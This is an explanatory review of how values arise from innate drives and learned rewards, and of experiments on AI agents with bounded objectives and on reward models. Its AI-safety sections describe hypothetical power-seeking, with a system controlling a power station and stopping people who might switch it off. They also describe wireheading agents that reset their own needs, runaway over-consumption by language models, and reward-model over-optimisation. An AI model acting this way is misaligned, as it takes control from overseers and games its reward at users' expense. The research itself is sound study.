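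These experiments make it likely that matching a standard learned from another animal can be rewarding. Young finches practise before they are old enough to court, so they can't have learned to value a good song from their own success with females. Two brothers with different tutors would find different notes rewarding, and studying their genes wouldn't reveal which notes. But their genes probably do cause young males to attend to an adult's song at a certain age and to find matching it rewarding.

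An adult bird's song already resembles his tutor's, so distorting it doesn't show whether his brain compares each syllable with the tutor's version or with his own usual one. Recordings from young birds whose tutors sang abnormal songs could distinguish these possibilities.

Even this learned reward can weaken when other drives are active. In 2023, Andrea Roeser and colleagues reported that when a male courted a female, his dopamine signal responded less to errors in his song and began responding to her calls. He appears to value accurate singing mainly when he is practising.

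Mineault and colleagues suggest that people might acquire aesthetic and cultural values in a similar way. A violinist who winces at a wrong note while playing alone does seem to resemble the finch. But the finch's genome prepares it to learn one kind of standard, and nobody has found a corresponding circuit for honesty or justice. A similar mechanism in humans would have to work for almost any standard that a culture can teach.

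### Why money doesn't satisfy

Drive reduction could not easily explain why people keep wanting more money. Mineault and colleagues discuss a possible explanation from a 2024 preprint by Lilian Weber and colleagues. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, whereas the reward from food never disappears completely. This may be because the body can store spare energy as fat but has no good way to store spare water. Weber's team speculated that the brain processes learned rewards such as money through the same pathways as rewards that don't saturate, such as food.

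The difference between food and water is familiar from experience, and storage is a reasonable explanation for it. The link to money is only a conjecture. Money might also stay attractive because it buys so many things. A person who has just eaten still needs somewhere warm to sleep, so money keeps its value even if every drive it serves can be satisfied.

An experimenter could offer paid work, before and after a large meal, to people who plan to spend the money on rent. The meal might make them less willing to work if money's value depends on the brain's pathways for food, but it should make little difference if they value money for what it buys, as long as it doesn't also make them sleepy.

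The published version, *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber, Yee and colleagues, 2025), argues that the reward that sustains eating comes from digestion, and that people are not aware of this reward. In this account, signals that come before digestion are secondary or proxy rewards, which help an animal learn and plan but cannot sustain eating by themselves. The finch's song doesn't easily fit this pattern, because nothing like digestion follows a good performance.

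### Mammalian drives and human culture

These mechanisms explain how one thing can become valuable, but not which values people end up with. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives a broad answer by dividing human values into mammalian values, human cognition and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, it uses seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven place the foundations of these systems mainly below the cortex, in circuits that humans share with other mammals.

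Sarma and Hay think much of what people call values developed historically, as thinking animals with mammalian emotions built societies. A child can learn the customs around food without reliving that history, and some customs may stop being useful when circumstances change, as the norms of a war zone do in peacetime. Sarma and Hay propose that an AI system start with the mammalian part of human values and learn the rest by observing people, since a learner with better initial assumptions needs fewer examples.

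Sarma and Hay also suggest that cultures may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose one friend wants to eat at an Indian restaurant because she likes spice, and another wants Italian because he likes noodles. A Thai restaurant would please them both. Sarma and Hay call the requests "positions" and the underlying tastes "values", and they hope that many conflicts between cultures are conflicts between positions rather than values.

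Tracing disputes back to mammalian values would probably reveal common ground in some cases, but shared drives can also cause conflict. Two rivals who both want to rule the same country can understand each other's motives perfectly well and still have no alternative that satisfies them both. Rage is also one of the seven systems, so tracing a dispute to its source could just as easily reveal hostility.

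The scheme also lists categories without explaining how a drive and a culture combine to produce a particular value. A follow-up paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), calls it "simply one possible framing of the problem" and acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) gives another version, with a category for specifically human elaborations of the reward systems, such as storytelling and giving gifts. The shift in boundaries is not a serious problem for a rough scheme, but the later version doesn't explain how drives and culture combine either.

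### Goals that people invent

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a mechanism for part of this process. People often pursue goals that nobody gave them and that serve no obvious need. Bruce Masters, for example, held a world record in 2014 for visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman suggests that the brain has a higher-level objective for choosing goals, and that each chosen goal then serves as a temporary reward function, equal to 1 when the person reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

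The higher-level objective is to do better than expected. For a goal g, it is

U(g) = V(g) − V̂(g)

where V(g) is the value the person would actually obtain by pursuing the goal and V̂(g) is their current estimate of it. Suppose a girl can tie her shoelaces every time and knows it. Both terms are 1, so the goal has no appeal. Flying by flapping her arms has no appeal either, because both terms are 0. She could jump onto a low wall 60% of the time but expects to manage only 20%, so that goal scores 0.4. Once she has learned what she can do, this score falls to 0 too, and she looks for something else.

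The proposal fits how children play. In one study that Gershman describes, four- and five-year-olds could get a pencil from a wall by reaching or by jumping. Most reached when an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult suggested playing a game. The proposal also explains why people can't make themselves happy by deciding that everything is rewarding. If everything were equally wonderful, nothing would be better than expected, and U would be 0.

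The framework doesn't fully explain how the brain can tell which goals will bring pleasant surprises. If the girl knew that her estimate was too low, she would presumably correct it, so she needs some other clue. She might learn, for example, that new physical games are usually more fun than she expects. Gershman acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm and that its predictions about how people choose goals still need testing.

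As a theory of values, it has a larger problem. People don't lose interest in honesty once they are good at it. Gershman allows for some lasting attachment by mixing the two quantities:

αV(g) + (1 − α)U(g)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Once the estimate is correct, U is 0 and the goal keeps a score of αV. But V measures only how reliably and how soon the person can reach the goal, so telling the truth and tying shoelaces could have the same score. Something else has to make honesty matter more, and social drives are an obvious candidate. The theory is more convincing about hobbies and ambitions than about moral commitments.

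It also need not be a break with innate drives. Gershman notes that such an agent, like a thirsty rat, still has a single fixed reward function if the state includes its internal condition. An appetite for doing better than expected would then be another innate drive, close to curiosity. He prefers two levels because planning is easier once the goal is fixed, and because people cling to goals they have chosen.

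### Values as dispositions

On a third view, it is a mistake to look for the reward function behind a person's values. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory. They argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to it, and that a person's values are the resulting dispositions, which need not aim at reward.

Suppose a boy breaks a cup and admits it, and his parents praise him. On this view, the praise strengthens his tendency to notice that he has done something wrong and then say so, without necessarily teaching him to want praise. Twenty years later he may admit a mistake at work even though he loses a promotion for it, because the tendency is still there. He may also turn down a job that would require him to lie, partly because he doesn't want to become a liar. His values then influence which rewards he receives in future,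 which helps preserve those values.

The actor-critic design in reinforcement learning is a precedent for this. It has a critic, which predicts reward, and an actor, which stores tendencies to act. Reward changes the actor, but the actor contains no estimate of reward and doesn't aim for it.

People aren't only actors in this sense, since they also choose restaurants for the pleasure they expect. The view is also hard to test, because a disposition that brings no reward should eventually weaken, and so should the value of a coin that buys nothing. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find people who know an act won't be rewarded, feel no expectation of reward, and do it anyway.

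### Where drives and values come apart

Many people believe heroin would feel extraordinarily good and still don't want to take it. This is only weak evidence against the claim that innate drives model human values, because the later misery could easily outweigh the pleasure. A better test is an imaginary pill that would make a father enjoy neglecting his children, with no ill effects on him and no regret. Most fathers would surely refuse it, although it would give them more reward for less effort. The dispositional view explains this easily, because the father cares about his children and the pill would do nothing for them. However, this is only a thought experiment, and people are not always right about what they would do.

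Addiction also shows that the reward inferred from people's behaviour can differ from their values. Gershman points out that many people with addictions plan skilfully. A 1985 study found that daily heroin users consumed about $36 worth a day and paid for it with organised economic activity. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a large reward for heroin from such behaviour, and might predict the behaviour well. But someone who took the inferred reward as a description of the users' values would help them get more heroin, even though many of them wish they could stop.

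People also condemn urges they never act on. A shopkeeper may be briefly delighted when a competitor goes bankrupt, then ashamed of it. Some societies admire a man who avenges an insult and others admire one who forgives it, even though their newborns presumably have much the same drives.

Someone who thinks values come from innate drives can reply that all of these judgements may rest on drives too. The father refuses the pill because sympathy and parental care make the thought of his neglected children painful now. The shopkeeper is ashamed because he imagines what his friends would think. Revenge and forgiveness could both come from a wish for approval, in places where people approve of different things. Similarly, finches with the same innate programme learn different songs from different tutors.

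This reply may well be right about the causes, though it relies on social drives whose circuits nobody has identified in humans. But even on this account, the drives alone don't determine the values. If the same wish for approval can lead one man to take revenge and another to forgive, we can't predict from the wish alone which of them will take revenge.

Even a complete causal explanation of a person's motives would not show which ones the person endorses. A woman might learn that her distrust of foreigners grew out of an innate tendency to favour her own group, and that her love for her daughter grew out of an innate drive to care for the young. She might then decide to resist the distrust but feel no less attached to her daughter, even though both explanations trace a feeling to an innate drive.

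Her verdicts must also have causes, which may include other drives. Someone who wanted to act on her values would still need to know the verdicts and whether she would stand by them after more thought. A list of her drives would be most useful for judging which verdicts could last. For example, a community could teach parents that they should care no more for their own children than for anyone else's, but the lesson would conflict with every parent's feelings, and the community would have to teach it again in each generation.

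## Experiments on artificial agents with several bounded objectives

An AI designer could use the structure of innate drives without copying their content. Hunger has an upper limit, and eating doesn't make up for a lack of water. A system whose objectives worked like this might be safer than one that maximises a single quantity.

### The argument from bounded objectives

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. A system with a bounded objective does best within a certain range, and going beyond that range is bad under the same objective, whereas more is always better under an unbounded one.

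In the paperclip thought experiment, a system that earns one point per paperclip and loses a million points for taking a city apart will still do so if the city's metal is enough for two million paperclips. If the system instead had a target of 1,000 paperclips, with a penalty for every paperclip above or below it, turning the city into paperclips would lower its score even without the penalty for taking the city apart. Without the penalty for exceeding the target, the system would have no reason to make two million paperclips, but also no reason to avoid making them. Mineault and colleagues regard the paperclip maximiser as an extreme case of failing to balance several objectives, a problem that makes AI systems less useful even when little is at stake.

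A system with a bounded goal may still seize resources, because it can rarely be certain that it has met the goal. If it is 99% sure that it has 1,000 paperclips, it could recount them, install cameras or take over the warehouse, and each step would make it a little surer. Recurring needs give it a stronger reason. A system that has to keep its battery charged for a century would benefit from controlling a power station and from stopping people who might switch it off. It could also hand the work to a second system, and an unbounded maximiser might be the easiest kind to build. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the analysis of power-seeking to several decision rules, so the concern isn't limited to perfect maximisers.

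Bounds limit how much such precautions are worth. Suppose the system loses 100 points if it misses the target. Raising its confidence from 99% to 99.99% is then worth 0.99 points, so a one-point penalty for seizing the warehouse would deter it. No fixed penalty would deter a system that could always gain more. But the designers still have to think of the penalty, and a need that recurs every day for a century can add up to far more than 100 points. Bounded objectives therefore make other safeguards easier to design but don't replace them.

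### Ways of combining objectives

Suppose that an agent can choose one of three plans, which provide different amounts of food and water.

| Plan | Food | Water | Sum | Sum of square roots | Worse-off objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |

Adding the amounts favours plan A, which provides no water. The designer can give water more weight, and with 70% of the weight on water, plan B scores higher, by 7.6 to 7.5. But the weights stay the same however thirsty the agent is. Mineault and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. If a designer turned the laws into a weighted sum, enough obedience would outweigh some harm to people. There are also compromises that an agent maximising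 a weighted sum would never choose, whatever the weights. If the options were 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or 4 of each, it would never choose the last.

Taking square roots makes the rule concave, so each additional unit counts for less than the one before. Plan B now scores higher because its 4 units of water are worth more than the 9 extra units of food in plan A.

A rule that considers only the worse-off objective selects plan C. Compared with plan B, it gives up 11 units of food for one unit of water, which is sensible if the agent would die without that unit and wasteful otherwise. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) look for a softer rule based on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021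 that an agent should meet a threshold on its safety objectives before pursuing performance. With a threshold of 4 units of water, the agent would reject plan A and then choose plan B for its food. Pihlakas suggests that the weight on a safety objective should instead grow exponentially as the agent moves further from the safe level.

None of these rules penalises excess. If the agent instead needs exactly 10 units of each resource, and the penalty is the squared distance from that target, the penalty is 15² + 10² = 325 for plan A, 72 for plan B and 50 for plan C. Plan C has the lowest penalty partly because plan B's 6 extra units of food count as much as the 6 units of water it lacks.

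The agent could also have a separate module for each objective and let the modules vote. The food module would choose plan A and the water module plan C, so plan B would get no votes even though it is second-best for both. If each module instead scored every plan by its value, the agent could add up the scores, and with square roots this would again select plan B. But if the food module's scores were ten times as large, plan A would win, so separate modules don't remove the need to decide how much each objective counts.

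### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they treated methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021; journal version 2022). They defend using several rewards and combining them with utility functions, and they want safety to be one of the objectives.

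A single reward can represent more than a weighted sum of today's food and water. The square-root rule, for instance, becomes an ordinary reward if the agent keeps track of its stock and earns the change in the stock's square root at each step. An agent with no food then earns 3 points for nine units, while an agent with 16 units earns 1 point for the same amount. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds a stock to the agent's state in a similar way, and proves that a planning algorithm can then minimise a homeostatic drive over any fixed number of steps.

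Limits on averages are harder to express. Suppose that a safe route earns 2 coins and causes no injuries, a risky one earns 10 coins and causes 2 injuries, and the agent may cause at most one injury per trip on average. The best policy is to take the risky route half the time, which earns 6 coins per trip. With a fixed penalty of less than 4 coins per injury, the agent would always take the risky route. With a higher penalty it would never take it, and at exactly 4 coins every mix of the two routes would score the same. An agent that keeps a record of its past injuries can meet the limit by alternating between the routes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites work by Pitis, Bailey and Ba, who argue that rational agents with several objectives must allow for rewards that depend on more than the current state.

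Even when one number can represent a goal, separate rewards may make the goal easier to learn or change. In an agent built like the *Reward Bases* model, for example, designers could make water count twice as much by changing only the weights.

### Separate learners for separate needs

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on learning. Their simulated agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four internal levels each had a setpoint of 5, started at 0.5, and fell by 0.004 per step. If the agent stayed in one corner, it would satisfy one need while the other three grew.

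One version of the agent had a single neural network whose reward was the fall in the overall drive level. The other, modular version had four smaller networks, each with a reward for only one need, and about the same total number of adjustable connections. At each step, the modular agent added up the four networks' values for every possible move and usually made the move with the highest total.

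Reinforcement learners normally need a period of random moves before they settle on a strategy. The single network improved as the researchers lengthened this period, but the modular agent, with almost no random moves, did at least as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need makes the agent explore in ways that help it learn about the others. When thirst determines the next move, for example, the hunger network learns about places where it would not have sent the agent.

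The modular agent also coped better with a disturbance. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single-network agent's levels were disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

Part of this second result probably comes from the reward formulas rather than the modules. The single network's drive level was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. If one level is stuck 15 units above its setpoint, removing a deficit of 3 in another need lowers the drive level only from 225.18 to 225, for a reward of 0.18. That need's own module would get a reward of 9 for the same change. The single network therefore had little incentive to correct deviations in the other needs. A fairer comparison would give the single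 network the sum of the four modules' rewards.

Each module also learns its values as if it would choose all the later moves, although the other modules can override its choices. With this experiment's discount factor of 0.5, only the next few steps matter much, but the resulting error could be larger in tasks that require long plans. Dulberg's group later developed the idea as "multiple selves", which Yoshida and colleagues describe as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action.

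### Gridworlds with hunger and thirst

Pihlakas, who wrote early versions of his paper with Joel Pyykkö, built a set of grid environments to test whether standard agents can handle bounded objectives. The usable area is 5 by 5 squares. In the simplest environment, an agent collects as much food as it can. In others, it loses points when its food or water level is too low or too high, and some of these add gold, which has no upper limit.

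The table gives average scores with layouts that changed between training and testing. DQN is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and its scores here are for the simplest network. Pihlakas trained DQN for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, but ran only one trial per task with the language model GPT-4o-mini because of the cost.

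| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Bounded food | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Bounded food and water | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Bounded food and water, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini were excellent at collecting unlimited food but did about as badly as moving at random once food had an upper limit. The handwritten rules did well, so the task was possible. When the layout was fixed, DQN's score for bounded food rose to −72.91, which is still poor.

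The scores suggest that some of these agents starved rather than consumed too much. GPT-4o-mini scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Two versions of the A2C algorithm got the same two scores in the fixed layout. An agent that never ate or drank would get the same score in any layout, whereas the score of an agent that overate would vary with how long it took to reach the food. GPT-4o-mini's score with gold is also what one would expect if it collected gold and still neglected both needs. If so, these failures have little to do with wanting too much of a bounded good, although ignoring hunger to collect gold is a failure of balance.

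Good scores can also be misleading. In a task where food regrows unless the agent eats it too quickly, an agent that moved at random got the best score, 9.04, because the food had time to spread before the agent found it. Pihlakas also saw DQN do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%, and he warns that even rare failures could be dangerous in long-term use.

### Language models that lose their balance

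In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and tested language models on the objectives alone. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks. At every step, the model received its current levels, a separate score for each objective and the full history of the trial, and answered with an amount to consume.

In the task with two needs, each level changes by a random amount between −5 and 3 per step, so it falls by 1 on average unless the model consumes something. The model gains 1 point for each unit it consumes. When a level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points per unit of distance at every step. If a level is at its target and the model consumes 20 units too many, it gains 20 points but then loses about 1,550 in total (200, then 190, then 180 and so on) before the level is back in range.

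Even so, both models often drove one of the levels far beyond its target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that one model increased its consumption at each step, and that sometimes a model neglected one of its needs. The models had little trouble with a single need, and they often managed two for tens of steps before failing. In some trials they succeeded to the end, but they usually didn't recover once they had failed.

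A third task had two unbounded objectives with diminishing returns and a limit of 10 units per step. The totals started at 110 and 120. Adding 10 to the smaller total earns 8.7 points, while adding 10 to the larger one earns 8.0 and incurs a penalty of 9 for imbalance. After ten steps of adding only to the larger total, the gain per step falls to 4.7 and the penalty rises to 54. Both models often concentrated on one objective anyway. An explicit hint about balance helped a great deal, though not in every trial.

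In the remaining task, the models harvested a renewable resource with a maximum stock of 20 units. A model that starts with a full stock can harvest 5 units per step indefinitely, but if it takes everything at once, only one unit per step grows back. One model harvested too little after letting the stock build up, and the other harvested too much, though it never exhausted the resource.

These results show that such failures happen, but they don't establish precise failure rates. A model that never failed in its ten trials could still have a true failure rate of up to 31% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The researchers also identified the patterns by reading the logs, so a count would depend on their judgement. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

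The cause of these failures is uncertain. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may fall back on unbounded maximisation when confused, or that they increasingly copy their own recent answers. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours copying but doesn't explain why the failures occur only with several objectives. One could test the copying explanation by hiding the history, which the researchers say the tasks don't strictly require. If the runaway consumption then stopped, copying would be the better explanation. A second test could remove the point given for each unit consumed, because a model that attended only to this positive number would overconsume even without a general tendency to maximise.

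### Agents that can reset their own needs

Wireheading means obtaining reward by tampering with the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing what the designer intended. A bounded reward might seem safe from wireheading because it limits what tampering can gain. Chase Metoyer tested this idea in the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

Metoyer's agents had to solve one of two puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. In KeyCorridor, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball. A quick solution earns almost 1 point, and one at the last moment earns about 0.1. The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and may grow over time. The drive level is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward is the fall in drive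 level. The drive level can't fall below zero, so the needs can add a net total of at most 0.75 points per episode.

Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with this action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it, and KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20. All agents learned through PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run.

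Under this reward function, the optimal agent would reset its needs once or twice and still solve the puzzle. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 of the 640 steps allowed, which earns 0.98 points, or about 0.83 after discounting. An agent that resets its needs immediately and then solves the puzzle earns about 0.75 + 0.83 = 1.58, minus a little because its needs regrow on the way. An agent that never solves the puzzle earns at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle, at the growth rates used with the reset action, and found a solution worth at least 1.46 in every one.

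The trained agents were far from optimal, and their choices among the seven actions remained close to random. In DoorKey, they took the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely opened the door (14–17%). When their needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6–10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance, and when their needs grew faster, they used it on 19–27%. This was enough to collect 93–96% of the 0.75 points available from their needs. Metoyer concludes that it is safer to say PPO failed to learn the task than to say it learned to tamper.

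One possible explanation is that random behaviour already satisfied the agents' needs. An agent that chose at random would use the reset about 91 times in a full episode. Each use gives an immediate reward, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may have masked the effect of the rare large one. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, but the training records are consistent with it. Of 77 runs in which an agent reached the goal and later failed, only 7 showed any sign that the agent had begun to learn the task before failing.

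Agents solved the task again when each reset carried a large enough penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, they solved it in all 20, though they learned more slowly than agents without the reset action. Metoyer had predicted only 3 of 20 at the higher penalty. In a simplified version of the puzzle, an optimal agent stops using the reset when the penalty exceeds 0.0114, which is between the two values tested. The penalty also reduces the reward from random behaviour. Ninety-one resets lose 0.91 points at the lower penalty and 9.1 at the higher one, so the higher penalty gives a near-random agent a much stronger reason to change.

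The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. In the version of PPO that rescales its learning signal within each batch, agents with no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with slowly growing needs solved it in all 20, but when they could also reset those needs, they solved it in one. Without the rescaling, agents that had only the task reward never solved it, so the same comparison is uninformative.

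Some agents without a reset action failed in another way, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey runs ended like this. The strategy was bad even by the agents' own reward, because it relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents did this early in training but then stopped.

Metoyer recorded predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including a formula for when agents would keep picking up the key and the idea that growing needs would make them learn faster. Reporting these failures makes the other results more credible, although nobody else verified when Metoyer wrote the predictions, and Metoyer calculated that solving is optimal only after the experiments. A more important limitation is that Metoyer used one algorithm, PPO, with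 nearly the same settings throughout. A different value for the setting that controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour might have changed the result.

### From small worlds to capable systems

In a small world, researchers can calculate the best possible behaviour and compare it with what an agent learns. This is how Metoyer could tell that the learning algorithm was at fault and not the reward function. Nobody could do the same calculation for an AI system that manages a hospital. A small world can also provide a counterexample to a general claim, as DoorKey does to the claim that a bounded reward is safe with any learning algorithm. But the result of 2 of 80 is not an estimate of how often other systems would fail, since it depends on PPO, the puzzle and a reset that carries no penalty.

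Most of the failures in these experiments reduced the agents' reward, so a more capable learner might avoid them. Another worry is that a system with bounded goals will seize resources to make sure that its needs stay met. This takes foresight and skill, so it may become more likely as systems improve. None of these experiments gave an agent a power station to seize or a person who might switch it off, so even a perfect score would not have shown that bounded objectives prevent this behavior.

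A larger grid could test part of this worry. Experimenters could let an agent lock other agents out of a food store, then vary how reliable the food supply was and how far ahead the agent could plan. If bounded needs discourage seizing resources, an agent that had enough should leave the store open when the supply was reliable. If it locked the store whenever there was a small chance of a shortage, and did so more often when it could plan further ahead, that would weaken the argument from bounded objectives. Pihlakas plans a related test in which an agent can create two kinds of helpers, one with suitable objectives and one that maximises without limit, and must learn to create only the first kind.

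## Drive-based reward compared with learned reward models

The designer of a small grid world can specify how much food an agent should have. Specifying what makes a letter of condolence kind or an explanation clear is much harder, so developers of language models often base the reward on judgements of the model's answers. They fit a neural network, the reward model, to these judgements and train the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. Like an innate drive, a reward model determines what a learner reinforces, but it is learned from judgements.

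### From comparisons to a score

A judge, either a person or another AI system, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a network r that gives every answer a score, on the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the formula that predicted the mouse's turns at a junction, with two answers in place of two directions.

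If the network gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability sigmoid(2 − 1), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the judge picks A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the judge picks B. In both cases, fitting raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, but the change is larger if the judge picks B, because the network gave that choice a lower probability.

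The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising this approach in 2017. Only the differences between scores affect how well the reward model fits its training data, so a score of 0 has no particular meaning. Under drive reduction, by contrast, a reward of 0 means the animal's need hasn't changed.

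### What developers use in 2026

Some developers have moved away from networks that output a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes using the language model itself to grade answers to hard-to-check tasks against written criteria. DeepSeek also trains the model's grading by reinforcement learning and reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

Other developers have kept closer to the original method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a language model as a judge, but trains it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, reward models and language-model judges. It describes reward models as efficient but easy to exploit, and the judges as harder to exploit but less consistent. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the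 material for reinforcement learning. Claude also uses Anthropic's written constitution to rank possible responses, and these rankings can help train later models.

When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers often don't use a reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual rule, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are easy to produce and harder to exploit, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), but they give the model little information to learn from when most of its attempts fail. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind, so for such tasks developers still depend on human judgement or an AI system's imitation of it.

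### The tenth helping

Suppose a diner is hungry enough for five helpings of noodles, and an AI system decides whether to serve another. A reward model whose only input is the dish might score every helping 3. The tenth helping would then add as much reward as the first, for a total of 30.

For the homeostatic reward, let the drive level D be the square of the difference between five and the number of helpings the diner has eaten. The first helping lowers D from 25 to 16, for a reward of 9. The fifth gives a reward of 1, and the sixth gives −1. The tenth raises D from 16 to 25, for a reward of −9, and the ten rewards sum to zero. A system trained on the homeostatic reward would stop serving after five helpings, while one trained on the fixed score would continue.

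A reward model can avoid this mistake. If its input includes a record of the whole meal, and judges have compared serving a tenth helping with clearing the table, it will probably learn to give the tenth helping a low score. But it can only use what is in the record, so if the diner is full after two helpings because of a late lunch, the score won't change unless the record includes the lunch.

The homeostatic reward has a different weakness. An animal's hunger tracks its own needs, but an AI system that stopped serving once it had met a need of its own would be no use to the diner, so the designer has to put the diner's state into the formula and find a way to measure it.

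| | Reward inferred from the brain | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers infer | A cause of valuing: which events reinforce an animal's behaviour | A judgement: which of two outputs a judge would choose |
| Source of data | Behaviour, neural recordings and experiments, mostly on animals | Comparisons by people or AI judges |
| Internal state | Changes with hunger, thirst and other needs | Matters only if the input describes it |
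| Saturation | Common for bodily needs, less clear for money or curiosity | Only if the judges' choices reflect it |
| Components | Probably several, which the brain may combine | Traditionally one score, though some developers combine several |
| Change over time | Within minutes as needs change, and over a lifetime | Fixed until developers retrain it |
| Inspection | A formula with a few setpoints is easy to read, but nobody has a complete one for a person | Developers can score any output, but the reasons for a score are hard to read unless they write the criteria down |

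The distinction between a cause and a judgement affects what the system learns to pursue. People judge an outcome partly by what they expect to follow from it, such as when they choose a car by how well it will age. Van Roy describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The reward fitted to their comparisons made the top of the ladder rewarding in itself, and the trained agent stopped there.

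To avoid this, Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that the formula should compare

rewards during the clip + V(state at the end of the clip)

for the two clips, and that developers should learn both the rewards and V from the choices. The top of the ladder could then have a high value without being a reward, like the maze junction that leads to water.

Human judgements have an advantage over drives if the aim is to capture what people endorse. Someone who wants to resist their distrust of foreigners can rate an answer lower for appealing to it. But judges also reward flattery and confident errors, so their quick comparisons can differ from what they would endorse after careful thought.

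### When higher scores mean worse answers

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score after the quality it is meant to measure has started to fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model initially gives three possible answers 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model overrates the rare one. Suppose it scores them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

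Average quality is 0.74 before training. It rises to 0.82 with λ = 0.1, because the model gives the best answer more often, but falls to 0.47 with λ = 0.02, because the model gives the worst answer 86% of the time. The reward model had seemed reliable because it ranked the two common answers correctly.

Some errors in a learned reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The harmful errors favour something the system being trained can learn to produce. For instance, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

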